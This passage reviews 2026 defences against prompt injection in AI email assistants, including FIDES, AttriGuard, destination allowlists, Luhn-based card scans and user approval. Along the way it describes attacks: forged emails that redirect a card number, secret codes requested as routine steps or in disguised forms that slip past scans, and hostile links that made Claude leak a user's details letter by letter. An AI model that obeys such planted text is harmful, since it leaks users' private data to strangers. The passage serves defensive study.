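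In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and none against FIDES. On office tasks such as email and calendar work, FIDES completed 59.0%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary assistant and 37.0% for one that used labels but didn't hide text. The drop was larger in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%, partly because many of those tasks involved following instructions in a file.

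These results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test used it, but a real provider doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also lists as an open problem how to choose which parts of a model's context to label separately.

The labels also don't stop an attacker from learning something from the assistant's pattern of actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and requests a harmless web page that many times. Whoever runs the site can count the requests to learn the number.

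### When the attacker needs the same tool as the user

A simpler defence gives the assistant only the tools it needs for the task. If Bob asks for a summary, the assistant can't send email. Costa and colleagues tested a version in which the model itself discards unnecessary tools at the start. This version reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't enough. A control-flow attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't, such as one that forwards email when Bob only wanted a summary. A data-flow attack uses the same tools as the task but changes what goes into them. If Bob asks for a reply to the hotel, the assistant must be able to reply, and an attacker can try to change the reply's address or content.

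The forged hotel email in the previous section is a data-flow attack because it makes the assistant send the number to the wrong address. Labels can help here because ordinary software assigns them, and that software can mark the whole body of the stranger's email as untrusted, even if part of it imitates a second message.

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, checks whether outside text caused an action:

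1. The assistant's model proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the outside text so that it sounds less like a command. "Forward Alice's message" might become "The text mentions forwarding Alice's message".
3. The assistant's model chooses again, with the same history but the rewritten text.
4. If it proposes an equivalent call, the software carries it out. Otherwise the software blocks the original call.

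The researchers compared AttriGuard with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and four kinds of fixed attack.

| Protection | Average attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 165 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32 seconds |

With Llama 3.3, AttriGuard also stopped every fixed attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4%.

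He and colleagues then tested AttriGuard against an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The other defences in this test, which did not include CaMeL, failed in 25% to 82% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini didn't help the attacker against AttriGuard.

Every attack that beat AttriGuard had a goal that could pass as part of the user's task, such as opening a web page for more information. This is a concern for Alice because sending her card number to a plausible hotel address looks like part of the booking.

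He and colleagues excluded cases where the user lets outside text fully determine the action the attacker wants. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar limit in four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES. If Bob tells his assistant to do whatever an email says, anyone who can write or alter that email can give the assistant orders.

### Limiting where data can go

In *The Framing Gap* (2026), Rahman and Kim tested which defences still work when hostile text doesn't look like an attack. Their simulated agent held a secret code, had instructions to protect it, and read a web page written by the attacker. When they reworded a request for the code as a routine technical step, GPT-4o's leak rate rose from 0% to as much as 100%, depending on the wording.

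They then compared defences on an agent running the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

| Defence | Share of reworded attacks that leaked the code |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Outside text in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 32.5% |
| List of approved destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows mean little, because results from identical runs could differ by about 13 percentage points. The last two defences worked because they didn't depend on the acting model recognising the attack. The list blocked every destination not on it, and the reader never received the secret. The separate planner and reader still gave a useful summary in nine out of ten harmless runs, but these tasks took only one step.

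Detecting attacks can still help. A separate model with instructions describing this kind of theft flagged all 80 hostile pages and no harmless ones. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound because they wrote the instructions with these attacks in mind.

A list of approved destinations would suit a company whose assistant writes only to colleagues. It suits Bob less well, because he may never have written to the hotel before. The code in the researchers' task was also easier to protect, because their agent never had a legitimate reason to send it, whereas Alice's number has to reach the hotel and nobody else.

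### Scanning outgoing mail for card numbers

The software could also scan outgoing emails for card numbers. To avoid flagging every long number, it can apply the Luhn test, a checksum that valid card numbers pass:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, including those that weren't doubled.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

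For the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the software doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s:

doubled digits = 8 + (7 × 2) = 22

other digits = 8 × 1 = 8

total = 22 + 8 = 30

The number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. If someone mistyped the last digit as 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

One in ten random sixteen-digit strings also passes, because whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of 10. If a company's outgoing mail contained 1,000 random sixteen-digit order numbers, the scan would flag about 100 of them.

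Like the output filters described earlier, the scan misses a number written in a form that doesn't match its pattern. Rahman and Kim tested this with a scan that looked for their secret code. When they requested the code in various forms, 56.7% of the attacks succeeded without the scan and 50.0% with it. An improved scan reversed the disguises they had anticipated and stopped all of those attacks, but one new disguise got past it every time.

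Even a perfect scan would flag Alice's number whether it was being sent to the hotel or to a thief. To tell the two apart, the scan would need a list of approved recipients or a decision from Bob.

### How carefully do people check?

Requiring Bob's approval before the assistant sends anything protects Alice only if he notices that something is wrong. The best available evidence is discouraging, though it comes from programming. Willison reports a study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, of 1,053 paid developers working with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

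Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the same actions. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, because it was making the checker the default for most plans. Bob might also pay more attention to a card number than a paid tester does to a command. But the testers did far too poorly to support relying on approval alone.

People check less carefully when software asks them too often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used labels to reduce approval requests in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action broke a rule.

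The researchers also built an assistant that can ask the user to approve a whole email instead of each action based on it. If a trusted colleague sends a list of ten jobs, the user approves the list once. This assistant completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anything, compared with 24.3% for the one that asked before every consequential action. The results show that labels can reduce interruptions, but the researchers assumed that users always make the right decision, so they didn't test whether people check the remaining requests properly.

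The content of the request also matters, because Bob has little to check if it reads only "Send this email?" A better request would show the card number and the full address, and warn him that the address came from a stranger's email. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and the data's origin for this purpose, because an attacker can't change the labels.

### What email assistants use in 2026

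The main products rely mostly on user approval, as described earlier for Google's Spark and ChatGPT, and on limits on where data can go. In September, *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* (Egbon, 2026) warned users not to let Claude send email without their approval.

Anthropic also restricts which web addresses Claude's chat product can open. Previously, Claude could open only addresses that came from the user, a web search or a page it had already opened. In July, Willison described how a researcher used links on a hostile page to make Claude spell out a user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

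OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts, including free ones, in June. It limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, and the limits don't depend on a model recognising the attack. OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at higher risk and made ChatGPT less useful in some ways. Willison takes its existence as a sign that the default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. Lockdown Mode doesn't keep hostile text out of ChatGPT's context, so a stranger's email could still make a summary wrong even if no data leaves.
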